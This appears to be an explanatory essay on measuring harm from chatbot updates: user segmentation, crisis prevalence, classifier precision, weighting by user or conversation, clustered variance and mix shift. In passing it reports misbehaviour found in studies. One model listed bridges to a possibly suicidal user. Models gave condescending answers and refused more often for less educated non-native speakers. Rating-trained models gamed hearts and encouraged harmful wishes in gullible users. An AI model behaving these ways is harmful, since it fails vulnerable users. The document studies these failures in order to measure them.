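A company has to find the people and conversations where harmful replies would do the most damage before it can count those replies separately. A vulnerable segment is a group of users whom a bad answer is more likely to harm, or who are less able to notice the harm and recover from it. A high-stakes segment is a group of conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as those about chest pain, an eviction or suicide.

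### What the data identify and what they miss

A company can define segments by person, by topic or by the situation in which someone is chatting. Every definition leaves some people out.

| Segment | Data that identify it | What the data miss |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Stated date of birth, identity checks, predictions from behaviour | Teenagers who give a false date and use the chatbot much as adults do |
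| Language | Language of the messages, app settings | People writing in their second language |
| Earlier distress | Warning signs in past conversations, surveys | New users and people who never mention their distress |
| Past usage | Messages or minutes before the test | Light users in trouble, people with several accounts |
| Health, law, money or self-harm | Automatic topic labels | Dangerous questions that look harmless |
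| Long conversations | Number of messages, time spent | Problems that grow over many short conversations |
| Late conversations | Time stamps and time zones | Crises during the day |

People can enter a false date of birth, so ChatGPT also predicts their age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active and usage patterns over time. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said that the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults and that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would be counted as adults in any comparison by age.

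When the system is unsure, OpenAI treats the user as a teenager. This protects more teenagers but also puts some adults in the wrong segment, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports their complaints. If the system misjudged only 2% of 900 million adults, the teenage segment would contain 18 million adults and 88 million teenagers, and its average would understate a harm confined to teenagers by about a sixth. Predictions can also change as new data come in, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, so an account could switch segments during a test.

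Topics are easier to observe because a model can label every conversation. In the Claude data from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 5% of conversations about health and wellness, several times the rate in software development. Topic labels therefore narrow the search, though most conversations on the higher-risk topics are harmless.

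A label can also miss the most dangerous conversations. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* describes a test in which GPT-4o was told about a lost job and asked about tall bridges in New York. The model expressed sympathy about the job and named some bridges. A labelling system might classify that exchange as geography and miss the possible suicide risk.

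Newer models do better when the danger is obvious. In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce published tests of 77 model variants with simulated users in crisis. The recent models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when details suggested the piece was about the user's own suicide. The remaining failures therefore often occur in ambiguous conversations, where a self-harm label is least reliable.

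Long conversations should be a separate segment because problems can build up gradually. Sharma and colleagues grouped the conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, and in most groups the problem grew worse as the conversation went on. *MHDash* (2026), a test platform for mental health assistants, is based on a similar concern, that signs of risk may emerge over many messages without appearing clearly in any one of them. But an update can change how long people chat, so a company should base its segments on behaviour from before the test.

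There is less evidence about late-night use. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* compares the chat histories of 766 people who filled in a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms wrote more about loneliness and support, and their late-night use also differed. The hour alone would be a poor guide to who is vulnerable, since many people work or study at night.

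Some warning signs are visible only across several conversations. OpenAI now uses safety summaries to carry these signs from one conversation to the next. In tests about suicide and self-harm, the summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's performance at replying safely by 39%. But in everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, so an ordinary preference test would have missed the improvement.

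Detection may also come too late. Common Sense Media, a non-profit group, used more than a dozen test accounts to check whether ChatGPT would alert parents when a teenager discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. OpenAI replied that most of the tests had probably ended before the alerts became active, which can take hours, but Common Sense Media said it had linked some accounts to a parent for long enough. If detection takes weeks, it will miss new users and people whose crisis began recently.

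### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show each of three kinds of warning sign. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted those percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
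|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the warning signs, had mental health clinicians review the guides, and used a detection system to look for the signs in real conversations. The definitions vary within the table. For suicide, the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

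OpenAI called these estimates initial and warned that they could change materially. Because the signs are so rare, a small change in the definition or detection system can greatly change the estimates. The same person can appear in more than one row, so the share of users with at least one of the signs could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%. The figures count signs in text, not diagnoses, and cannot show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's condition.

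Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 Claude conversations (0.33%) in December 2025. This figure is a share of conversations and comes from a different chatbot, so it doesn't show that crises have become more common since OpenAI's estimate.

Estimates of how many people use AI for mental health support range from 3% to 70% of AI users. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) settled on 27% as an approximation and attributed the wide range partly to inconsistent definitions. A company comparing updates should therefore use the same definition each time, even if it is imperfect.

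### Why most flagged users may be false alarms

Suppose a company tests an update on a million users, of whom 0.15% are at risk of suicide. The company's classifier flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
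| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users are at risk, or about 12%. This share is the classifier's precision. With prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity c,

precision = (s × p) / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of the people who are not at risk, but there are 666 such people for every person who is at risk.

These false alarms dilute any harm that the company measures. Suppose the update lowers satisfaction by 0.50 for people at risk and raises it by 0.02 for everyone else. The average change among flagged users is then

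0.119 × (−0.50) + 0.881 × 0.02 = −0.042

The company would see a loss about one twelfth as large as the real one. If people at risk lost 0.10 instead, the flagged group would appear to gain 0.006. Any loss smaller than about 0.15 would look like an improvement, even though the company had examined vulnerable users separately.

A stricter classifier, with 99.9% specificity but only 60% sensitivity, would miss 600 of the 1,500 people at risk, but precision would rise to 47% and the measured loss to 0.23. It is usually better for measuring harm, unless the people it misses are the ones the update harms most. A company trying to help people in crisis may still prefer the first classifier, because it misses far fewer of them.

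A second check on the flagged users could raise precision further. If it had the same error rates as the first classifier and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would flag 1,215 people who are at risk and only about 100 others. But the mistakes are likely to be related, since both checks could wrongly flag a novelist writing about suicide.

The company can also correct for the dilution if it knows the classifier's precision. It subtracts the part of the average that comes from wrongly flagged users and divides the rest by the precision, 0.119. But this multiplies the margin of error by about eight, and it assumes that wrongly flagged users respond to the update like everyone else, which may not be true of people who write about distress for other reasons.

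In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges the same problem, compares its system to a medical test for a rare disease, and says it accepts some false positives to find enough of the unsafe conversations. A classifier with a specificity of 99% would flag about 1% of users even if nobody was at risk, which is more than six times OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. OpenAI's detection must therefore be more specific than the classifier in this example, or the company must have corrected for false alarms. OpenAI did not publish its system's error rates with the estimates.

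Researchers have measured these error rates for a classifier that looked for mental health conversations in WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The medical reference service epocrates reports a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 67%, based on 370 conversations labelled by people. The precision is that high because mental health conversations were fairly common, making up about 10% of the labelled set, as calculated from those three figures. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the precision would be below 3% for something that affected 0.15% of conversations.

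### Heavy use and emotional use

Companies record everyone's usage, so they can easily define a segment of heavy users, though average usage is a poor guide to their behavior. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but up to 2% of them use it for more than three hours straight, according to the OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). With 100 million under-age users, 2% would be 2 million people.

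In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. They used automatic classifiers to look for signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support or expressing affection.

OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* examined about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. Even in this group, emotional use was concentrated among a few people. The majority of users showed most of the signs rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The paper warns that platform averages may not reveal effects on such a small group.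 An average over heavy users could also hide these effects, because most heavy users use the chatbot in ordinary ways.

Phang and colleagues followed many of these people for weeks. Over that time, some showed more emotional signs and others showed fewer. The team could not tell whether the chatbot had caused the increases, because they knew nothing about events in the users' lives.

The collaboration also ran a 28-day experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Of the 2,539 they recruited, 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

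People were randomly assigned to a type of chatbot, so we can say that the type affected how long they used it. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. This comparison is harder to interpret because the voices also changed how much time people spent, so the adjustment removes any good or bad effect the voices had by keeping people talking.

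Heavy users still had worse outcomes after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels of loneliness, dependence and social activity. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people would have been better off without one. Its heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes a day, far less than the hours at a time that cause the most concern.

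One comparison suggests that a chatbot's effect depends on the user's condition at the start. Among people who were already highly dependent on the chatbot, those who used the engaging voice became less dependent than those who used text. But the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, when the voice could already have affected it. A company makes the same mistake if it segments users after they start using the new version.

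### Less education or less English

A model can also give people worse answers because of information it has about them. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions together with a short biography of the user. The biographies varied the user's education, country and command of English. The questions included 817 that tested common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

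On the misconception questions, all three models gave fewer correct answers to users with less education and to non-native English speakers than when there was no biography. Across both sets of questions, the largest drop was for less educated non-native speakers. The differences were smaller on the science questions, where GPT-4's declines for less educated users were not statistically significant.

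Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when no user biography was given. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of the ones given to less educated users. Sometimes the model told the user that a question was too technical for someone with their background, though it answered the same question correctly for others.

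The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, which are at least two years old and several generations behind the current ones, so today's models may not make the same errors at the same rates. The biographies may also have exaggerated the effect, because some were close to caricature and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. But a chatbot with memory can now learn the same facts from earlier conversations, which makes the set-up less artificial.

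An A/B test could easily miss a difference like this. A company can detect the language of a message, but it may have no record of the user's education or first language. Phang and colleagues noted that ChatGPT did not collect much of the information they wanted, including gender and previous experience with AI. Their classifiers also covered only conversations in English. A company that measures harm with English-only tools will know least about users who write in other languages.

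### Vulnerability as a circumstance

Distress can begin overnight, unlike changes in a user's education or first language. Sharma and colleagues treated vulnerability as something anyone can experience, for example after a bereavement or during isolation. They rated it on the same scale as the potential for disempowerment. At the lowest level, the user is stable, has good support and can cope with the stress in their life. At the highest, the user's ability to make decisions is severely compromised, as in an acute crisis. Conversations with more vulnerable users more often had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

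The number of people a company should think of as at risk depends on whether the same users show signs of risk each week. If 0.15% of ChatGPT's billion weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, that is 1.5 million people in a given week. Over a year, the total would still be 1.5 million if they were the same people every week, but 78 million if they were different people every week. The true number is somewhere in between, and one week's data can't narrow it down.

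A list of vulnerable users drawn up in January will be partly out of date by March, because some users will have recovered and others will have started to struggle. A company can instead label each conversation by the user's condition at the time, using what the user wrote before the new version replied.

A user's past condition still helps show whether they are vulnerable now. In the month-long experiment, people's loneliness and emotional dependence at the start each strongly predicted their level at the end. Some people also remain at risk for years. The practical choice is to judge vulnerability from recent history as well as the current conversation, and to let the "vulnerable" label expire.

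### Privacy and wrong labels

Searching for vulnerable users means analysing some of the most private things people write. Phang and colleagues limited the intrusion by using software to label the conversations, for example by whether a user had sought support, and keeping only the labels. No person read the text. But to follow people over time, the team had to link the labels to internal user identifiers, and a series of labels about loneliness or dependence is sensitive even without the text.

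Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately to protect users' privacy. This avoids building a record of each person, but it cannot detect problems that develop over several conversations. A company can reduce this conflict between privacy and detection by deleting labels soon after a test, but then it cannot look for harms that take months to appear.

Phang and colleagues argued that users should know about experiments on emotional well-being and choose whether to take part, particularly when researchers are looking for psychological harm. Ordinary A/B tests assign people without asking them each time. If a company relied on volunteers, it might get few people in crisis, and those who volunteered could differ from those in crisis who didn't.

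How much harm a wrong label does depends on how it is used. In the example with 12% precision, 88% of the people flagged as at risk of suicide were not. If the label is used only to calculate an average, the mistake does them little harm. If the chatbot starts treating them as suicidal, or another person sees the label, it can embarrass or stigmatise them. Wrong labels already affect ChatGPT users through age prediction. Adults mistaken for teenagers lose full access, which they can restore by giving a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them.

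Labelling users can also make a model's behaviour worse. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the models they tested gave worse answers to users described as having little education. Williams and colleagues trained a model on user ratings, and it learned to encourage harmful wishes in users whose profiles described them as gullible. A company that labels users to measure harm should keep those labels out of the model's instructions and training data, unless it has tested them and found that they improve the replies, as OpenAI did with its safety summaries.

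## Whose experience the metric counts

After choosing which users and conversations to examine, a company must still choose the unit of analysis, which is whether its metric counts each message, each conversation or each user once. This choice can determine whether the same data show a gain or a loss.

### One update, three averages

Imagine a test with 100 users. Ninety light users hold 2 conversations each, and ten heavy users hold 40 each. The update lowers the light users' satisfaction by 4 points on a 100-point scale and raises the heavy users' by 6.

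user average = (90 × (−4) + 10 × 6) / 100 = −3.0

conversation average = (180 × (−4) + 400 × 6) / 580 = +2.9

If the chatbot sends 5 messages in a light user's conversation and 10 in a heavy user's, the message average rises even more:

| What the metric counts once | From light users | From heavy users | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | 90 | 10 | −3.0 |
| A conversation | 180 | 400 | +2.9 |
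| A message | 900 | 4,000 | +4.2 |

All three averages are correct. About seven in ten conversations go better even though nine in ten users are worse off. A company that reports only the share of conversations that improved would ship an update that most of its users like less.

The gap between the user and conversation averages follows a simple rule. If N is a user's number of conversations, then

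conversation average − user average = Cov(N, effect) / mean of N

The covariance, Cov, is positive when people who chat more also gain more. The two averages agree if everyone chats equally often, or if the effect is unrelated to how often people chat. Neither is a safe assumption for a chatbot. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) treats the equally weighted effect and the size-weighted effect as separate quantities, each with its own estimator and margin of error.

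Analysts can switch between averaging over page views and averaging over users without meaning to. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, simulated 1,000 groups of observations, which could stand for users with different numbers of page views. The larger groups had higher click rates. The true rate over all observations was 0.667, but a mixed-effects model, a standard method that weights the groups more equally, gave 0.547. The researchers call that estimate severely biased, which is fair if the question is about page views, but 0.667 would be more open to objection if the question were about the typical user.

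How rare a problem seems also depends on whether the metric counts users or messages. In OpenAI's October 2025 estimates, the share of users who showed signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT was five times the share of messages that did.

### People who never press the button

Thumbs ratings add further weighting because the average covers only the answers that somebody chose to rate, and few answers are rated. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) and about 2% of conversations. The study excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, so these were fairly regular users.

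Response rates also depend on whether they are calculated per user, per conversation or per message. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), which describes Meta's early chatbot BlenderBot 3x, reports that 31% of users gave at least one thumbs up or down. But users rated something in only 19% of conversations, and they rated fewer than 5% of the chatbot's messages.

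Heavy users may also be more willing to rate. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely to have given a thumbs up or down. The association was weak, and the sample did not represent ChatGPT's users. If heavy users do rate more often, that would add to the weight they already get from having more conversations. Suppose the heavy users in the example rate 4% of their conversations and the light users rate 1%. Heavy users would then supply about 8 of every 9 ratings, and the average over rated conversations would rise by 5.0 points, while the average over users would still fall by 3.0.

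A stable imbalance like this at least affects both versions equally. An update can also change who responds. Suppose 80% of conversations satisfy the user under the old version. Satisfied users press thumbs up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs down 3% of the time. The share of ratings that are positive is

0.80 × 1% / (0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 3%) = 57%

Suppose the new version satisfies users in only 75% of conversations, but its apologies make dissatisfied users half as likely to press thumbs down. The share of ratings that are positive rises to 67%. Randomly assigning users to versions does not prevent this, because people decide whether to rate after seeing the answers, so those who rate the new version may differ from those who rate the old one.

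*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem at Meta, which trained models to get more "Love" reactions, or heart emojis. Users of the Meta AI chatbot gave hearts to about 0.1% of its messages, often to end a conversation warmly. In an A/B test against a baseline, the most strongly trained version got 28% more hearts, but it also said goodbye too much, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

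Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart in the training data. At that rate, the extra goodbyes would explain only about 2 points of the 28% rise, and a more cheerful tone probably explains more. Hearts were concentrated in uses such as companionship and personal writing, and the biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. So the overall heart rate reflects how people felt in emotional conversations much more than whether someone got the right answer to a tax question.

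Unlike the positive share of ratings, hearts per message keeps messages without a reaction in the denominator, which makes the comparison between versions fair. A rise could still mean either that people are happier or that they are more inclined to press the button. A company can look for signs of the latter by checking the response rate in each group. It can also ask a random sample of users for their opinion, or have graders read a random sample of all conversations. Thumbs cover only the conversations that users are willing to rate, while graders can read any of them.

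Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the mood of developers' follow-up messages. It detected a positive or negative mood in about 8% of interactions, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating, and its labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases they checked. This method still misses people who get annoyed but don't say so. Negative conversations ran to about 10 turns and neutral ones to about 4, so averaging over messages gives each negative conversation more weight than averaging over conversations does.

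### Short tests and heavy users

Counting each user once does not fully solve the weighting problem, because only users who visit during the test are counted. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half visit on any given day with a probability of 50%. A one-day test would include all 100 heavy users but only about 50 light ones, so heavy users would make up two thirds of the test despite being half of the population.

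In the example with 90 light users and 10 heavy ones, suppose that heavy users chat every day and each light user has a 10% chance of chatting on any given day. The user average then depends on how long the test runs:

| Length of test | Heavy users in the test | Light users in the test (expected) | User average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 9 | +1.3 |
| 7 days | 10 | 47 | −2.2 |
| 14 days | 10 | 69 | −2.7 |
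| Everyone | 10 | 90 | −3.0 |

A company that stopped the test after a day would get the sign wrong. The conversation average would be just as positive after two weeks as after one day, because heavy users hold about 69% of conversations on a typical day. It would still hide the light users' loss.

A user who visits on any given day with probability p has a probability of (1 − p)^k of missing a k-day test entirely. In the 200-user example, a week is enough to catch 99% of the light users. The bias lasts much longer if some people hardly ever visit. A k-day test is likely to miss people who visit less than about once in k days. Doubling the test's length halves that threshold visiting rate, and also halves the number of people below it if very light users are spread evenly across the lowest rates. Wang and colleagues prove that in that case the bias shrinks roughly as 1/k, and they say that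 very light users are a significant share of the audience of many websites.

The metric in their proof is each user's total outcome per day of the test, averaged over users. The missing people would have added almost nothing to the total, but they belong in the denominator. Leaving them out makes the effect look too large without changing its sign. With a metric that gives each person's satisfaction equal weight, leaving them out can change the effect's sign, as in the table.

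Their correction uses the jackknife, a method that recalculates an estimate after leaving out part of the data. The analyst

1. estimates the effect from all k days,
2. leaves out one day at a time, estimates the effect from the other k − 1 days, and averages the k results, and
3. multiplies the full estimate by k and subtracts k − 1 times that average.

If the estimate from k days equals the true effect a plus a bias of b/k, the bias cancels in the last step, which gives (ka + b) − ((k − 1)a + b) = a.

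In simulated 14-day tests with 1,000 users on each version and a true effect of 1/3, the uncorrected estimate was too high by 0.0220 on average. The correction changed this error to −0.0022, within the simulation's margin of error. In a harder simulation, where the effect was strongest when users were new to the change, the correction reduced the bias from 0.0373 to 0.0132. Some error is expected there because the formula assumes that a user's effect stays the same from day to day. The correction can also overshoot when there are no very light users. It would change the 14-day result in the table from −3.0 to about −3.2.

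A more serious limitation for chatbots is that the correction assumes the update does not change how often people visit. Wang and colleagues say this holds in most of the experiments they know of. But most of Meta's updates to its AI characters made people engage more often, and an update that makes people more dependent presumably would too. The company should compare active days between the two groups before using the correction.

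The rules for including data can bring the bias back. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares two rules that Microsoft could use in a 14-day test. The "open" rule keeps all data from everyone who appears. The "bounded" rule follows each person for seven days from their first visit and drops anyone who first appears in the second week. These late arrivals are disproportionately light users. In the paper's example, the bounded rule would keep about 47 of the 90 light users, compared with 69 under the open rule. The researchers prefer the open rule in most cases, mainly because including more users gives a more precise estimate.

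### When extra weight on heavy users helps

Whether extra weight on heavy users is a fault depends on which users the update harms. If the effects in the example were reversed, so that heavy users lost 6 points and light users gained 4, the user average would rise by 3.0 and the conversation average would fall by 2.9. A company worried about emotional dependence, which is more common among heavy users, would see a warning in the conversation average. Heavy users also supply more conversations for graders to read, so a rare kind of harmful reply to them is easier to find.

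This only works if the measured outcome gets worse when people are worse off, so it can backfire when the outcome is return visits or thumbs ratings. Giving heavy users extra weight also doesn't help when the harm falls on newcomers, or on someone who opens the chatbot once, in a crisis. A person who gets one terrible answer and never returns contributes a single conversation, while a satisfied heavy user contributes 40.

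A company can oversample heavy users so that it doesn't rely on luck to include enough of them. It can then report their results separately and weight them back to their true share in the overall average.

### Forty conversations from one person

Even the right average is uncertain. A/B tests usually assign each user to one version for the whole test. One person's conversations tend to resemble each other, because people bring the same topics, temper and standards to each one. Forty conversations from one person therefore provide less evidence about an update than one conversation from each of forty people.

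If each of K users holds m conversations, the variance of the conversation average is the usual variance for K × m independent conversations multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two conversations from the same user. With 40 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 8.8, so the true margin of error is about three times what an analyst would get by treating the conversations as independent. If ρ is 1, a user's 40 conversations provide no more information than one.

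Real users differ in how much they chat, so Deng and colleagues recommend the delta method. For each user i, the analyst adds up the satisfaction scores from all of her conversations, S_i, and counts the conversations, N_i. The conversation average R is then a ratio of two averages over users, mean S divided by mean N. The delta method approximates the ratio by a straight line near its true value, which gives

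Var(R) ≈ [Var(S) − 2R × Cov(S, N) + R² × Var(N)] / (K × (mean N)²)

The expression in square brackets is the variance of S_i − R × N_i across users. S_i − R × N_i is how far a user's total is above or below what it would be if all her conversations had the average score. Similar conversations from one user push her total in the same direction, so the variance already accounts for their similarity. The analyst does this for each version and adds the two variances to get the variance of the difference.

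In the 1,000-group simulation, the average had a standard deviation of 0.00895 across simulated datasets. The delta method gave an estimate of 0.00908, while treating every observation as independent gave 0.00522. An A/B test using the lower estimate would find a "significant" difference between two identical versions about 25% of the time instead of 5%.

Economists usually solve the same problem with clustered standard errors. They run a regression on the individual conversations, then add up each user's errors before squaring them, so that errors in the same direction accumulate instead of being treated as independent. Deng, Lu and Qin (2021) show in *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* that the two methods are equivalent, so a company can use whichever its software supports.

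In its heart-emoji experiment, Meta randomly assigned users to chatbot versions, but Han and colleagues calculated significance as if each of the million prompts per version were independent. A moderately trained version got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, with a p-value of 0.034. That result would no longer be significant if clustering raised the variance by just 17%. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of 0.02 among prompts from the same user would be enough, and some people surely give hearts much more freely than others. The 28% rise for the strongly trained version is more robust, since the variance would have to be about nine times as large to make it insignificant.

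A conversation average may depend mostly on a few people, and a correctly calculated margin of error accounts for this. If each user's conversations were all alike, the conversation average from the 100 users in the example would be about as precise as one from 21 equally active users, because the ten heavy users dominate it. The ordinary formula for independent observations works for the user average, since each user supplies one number. The delta method would give an accurate margin of error for the conversation average of +2.9, but it would not turn that average into the user average, which is −3.0.

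### Choosing the unit

A message is the right unit when a single reply can cause harm, as with instructions for a dangerous drug combination, and the company wants to know how often the model writes such replies. It is a poor unit for flattery that builds up over an hour, because each reply may look fine on its own. Graders need the whole conversation to detect that kind of flattery and to judge whether the chatbot finished a task. If people keep everything in one long chat, the company may need to split it by day or topic.

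The user is the right unit for judging whether people are better off, and a decision about release should normally include a user average. Counting users also shows whether harm is concentrated. Suppose 12 of the 580 conversations in the example contain a harmful reply. That is 2.1% of conversations, whether the replies went to twelve people or one. The share of users with at least one harmful reply would be 12% if they went to twelve people and 1% if they all went to one. That one person may need more urgent attention than any of the twelve who each received a single harmful reply.

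The share of users who get a harmful reply also needs a stated period, because a user's risk grows with each conversation. If each conversation carries a 0.1% chance of a harmful reply, a user has a 0.2% chance of getting at least one in 2 conversations and a 3.9% chance in 40.

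## When a changing mix of conversations reverses the result

An update can change which conversations people have as well as how those conversations go. Imagine a chatbot that people use for everyday chat and for personal advice, where the new version does slightly worse at both:

| Type of conversation | Share of conversations, old → new | Satisfied users, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 50% → 80% | 90% → 88% |
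| Personal advice | 50% → 20% | 60% → 55% |
| All conversations | 100% | 75% → 81.4% |

Overall satisfaction rises by 6.4 points because a larger share of conversations are now the kind people rate highly. A change in the proportions behind an average is called a mix shift.

### Reversal and masking

This is an example of Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) stresses that the result must reverse in every subgroup. In the earlier examples, the average hides harm to a few users while most gain. This is masking, and it can happen even when the mix of conversations stays the same.

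People often use the name "Simpson's paradox" for both reversal and masking. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined how training a language model against one bias affects its others. The pooled results showed no side effects, but in ambiguous situations the models had become significantly more biased about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox. By the stricter definition it is masking, since the models got worse only in some situations.

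Random assignment prevents reversal but not masking. If a company assigns users at random, any segment it defined beforehand makes up the same share of both groups, apart from small chance differences. The average treatment effect (ATE) must then lie between the smallest and largest segment effects. This means the ATE can't be positive if the update harms every segment, though it can easily be positive if the update harms 1% of users.

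This holds for differences in satisfaction, but not for odds ratios, another common way to report an effect. The odds are the number of satisfied users divided by the number who are dissatisfied. Suppose an update raises satisfaction from 50% to 75% in one half of users and from 75% to 90% in the other half. The odds triple in both halves, but overall satisfaction goes from 62.5% to 82.5%, which multiplies the odds by only 2.8. The overall odds ratio still shows an improvement, but it is smaller than the odds ratio in either half.

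### Splitting the change into two parts

An analyst can calculate how much of a change comes from the mix. Take one type of conversation, with share w₀ and satisfaction r₀ on the old version, and w₁ and r₁ on the new one. Its contribution to the overall average goes from w₀r₀ to w₁r₁, and

w₁r₁ − w₀r₀ = (r₁ − r₀) × (w₀ + w₁)/2 + (w₁ − w₀) × (r₀ + r₁)/2

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the mixed terms cancel. The first part is the change in satisfaction at the average share, and the second is the change in share at the average satisfaction. Adding up each part over both types gives

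within-type effect = (−2 × 0.65) + (−5 × 0.35) = −3.05 points

mix effect = (0.30 × 89) − (0.30 × 57.5) = +9.45 points

The two effects add up to the observed rise of 6.4 points. The mix effect is large because everyday chat scores about 30 points higher than advice. If people rated both types equally, changing the mix would not move the average.

Using average shares is a convention. With the old mix, the within-type effect is −3.5 points, and with the new mix it is −2.6. Both are negative because both types got worse, but if one type had improved, the choice of weights could determine whether the effect was positive or negative. A company should choose the weights before it sees the results. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) recommends analysing segments separately, then combining them with weights based on users or observations. The weights also have to be the same for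 both versions. An ordinary pooled average weights each version by its own conversations, which produced the misleading 6.4 points.

How real chatbots compare depends on the type of task. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined a public ranking based on people's preferences between models. On one kind of task, a model won 138 comparisons and lost 30, but these tasks were so rare in the data that this record barely affected its overall rank. A different mix of prompts could produce a different ranking of the same models.

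### Rollouts that change the traffic split

A staged rollout can also shift the mix, because the share of users with the new version grows over time. In *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (2009), Crook, Frasca and colleagues warned that this makes it easy to pick the wrong winner. Ronny Kohavi, a co-author, used a simplified example in a Microsoft talk that year. A website has a million visitors a day and counts how many convert, for example by buying something. On Friday 1% of visitors get the new version, and on Saturday 50% do.

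| | Friday | Saturday | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) |
| New version | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

The new version does better than the old one on each day but worse overall. This happens because Saturday, when people convert less, accounted for about 98% of the new version's visitors but 34% of the old version's. The same effect could make a harmful version look good if its share of traffic grew just as satisfaction was rising for other reasons.

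Analysts can correct for this by comparing the versions within each day, then averaging the daily results using the same weights for both versions. Each day had a million visitors, so each gets a weight of one half. With these weights, the new version's average conversion rate is 1.75% and the old version's is 1.51%.

A company can also avoid pooling by measuring the effect only while half the users have the new version, for at least a week, as Xu and colleagues advise LinkedIn's teams to do. But it matters which users the company counts. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) considers tests in which everyone keeps the version they got on their first visit. Analyzing only the people assigned in the last stage would leave out many frequent users, because they tend to arrive early.

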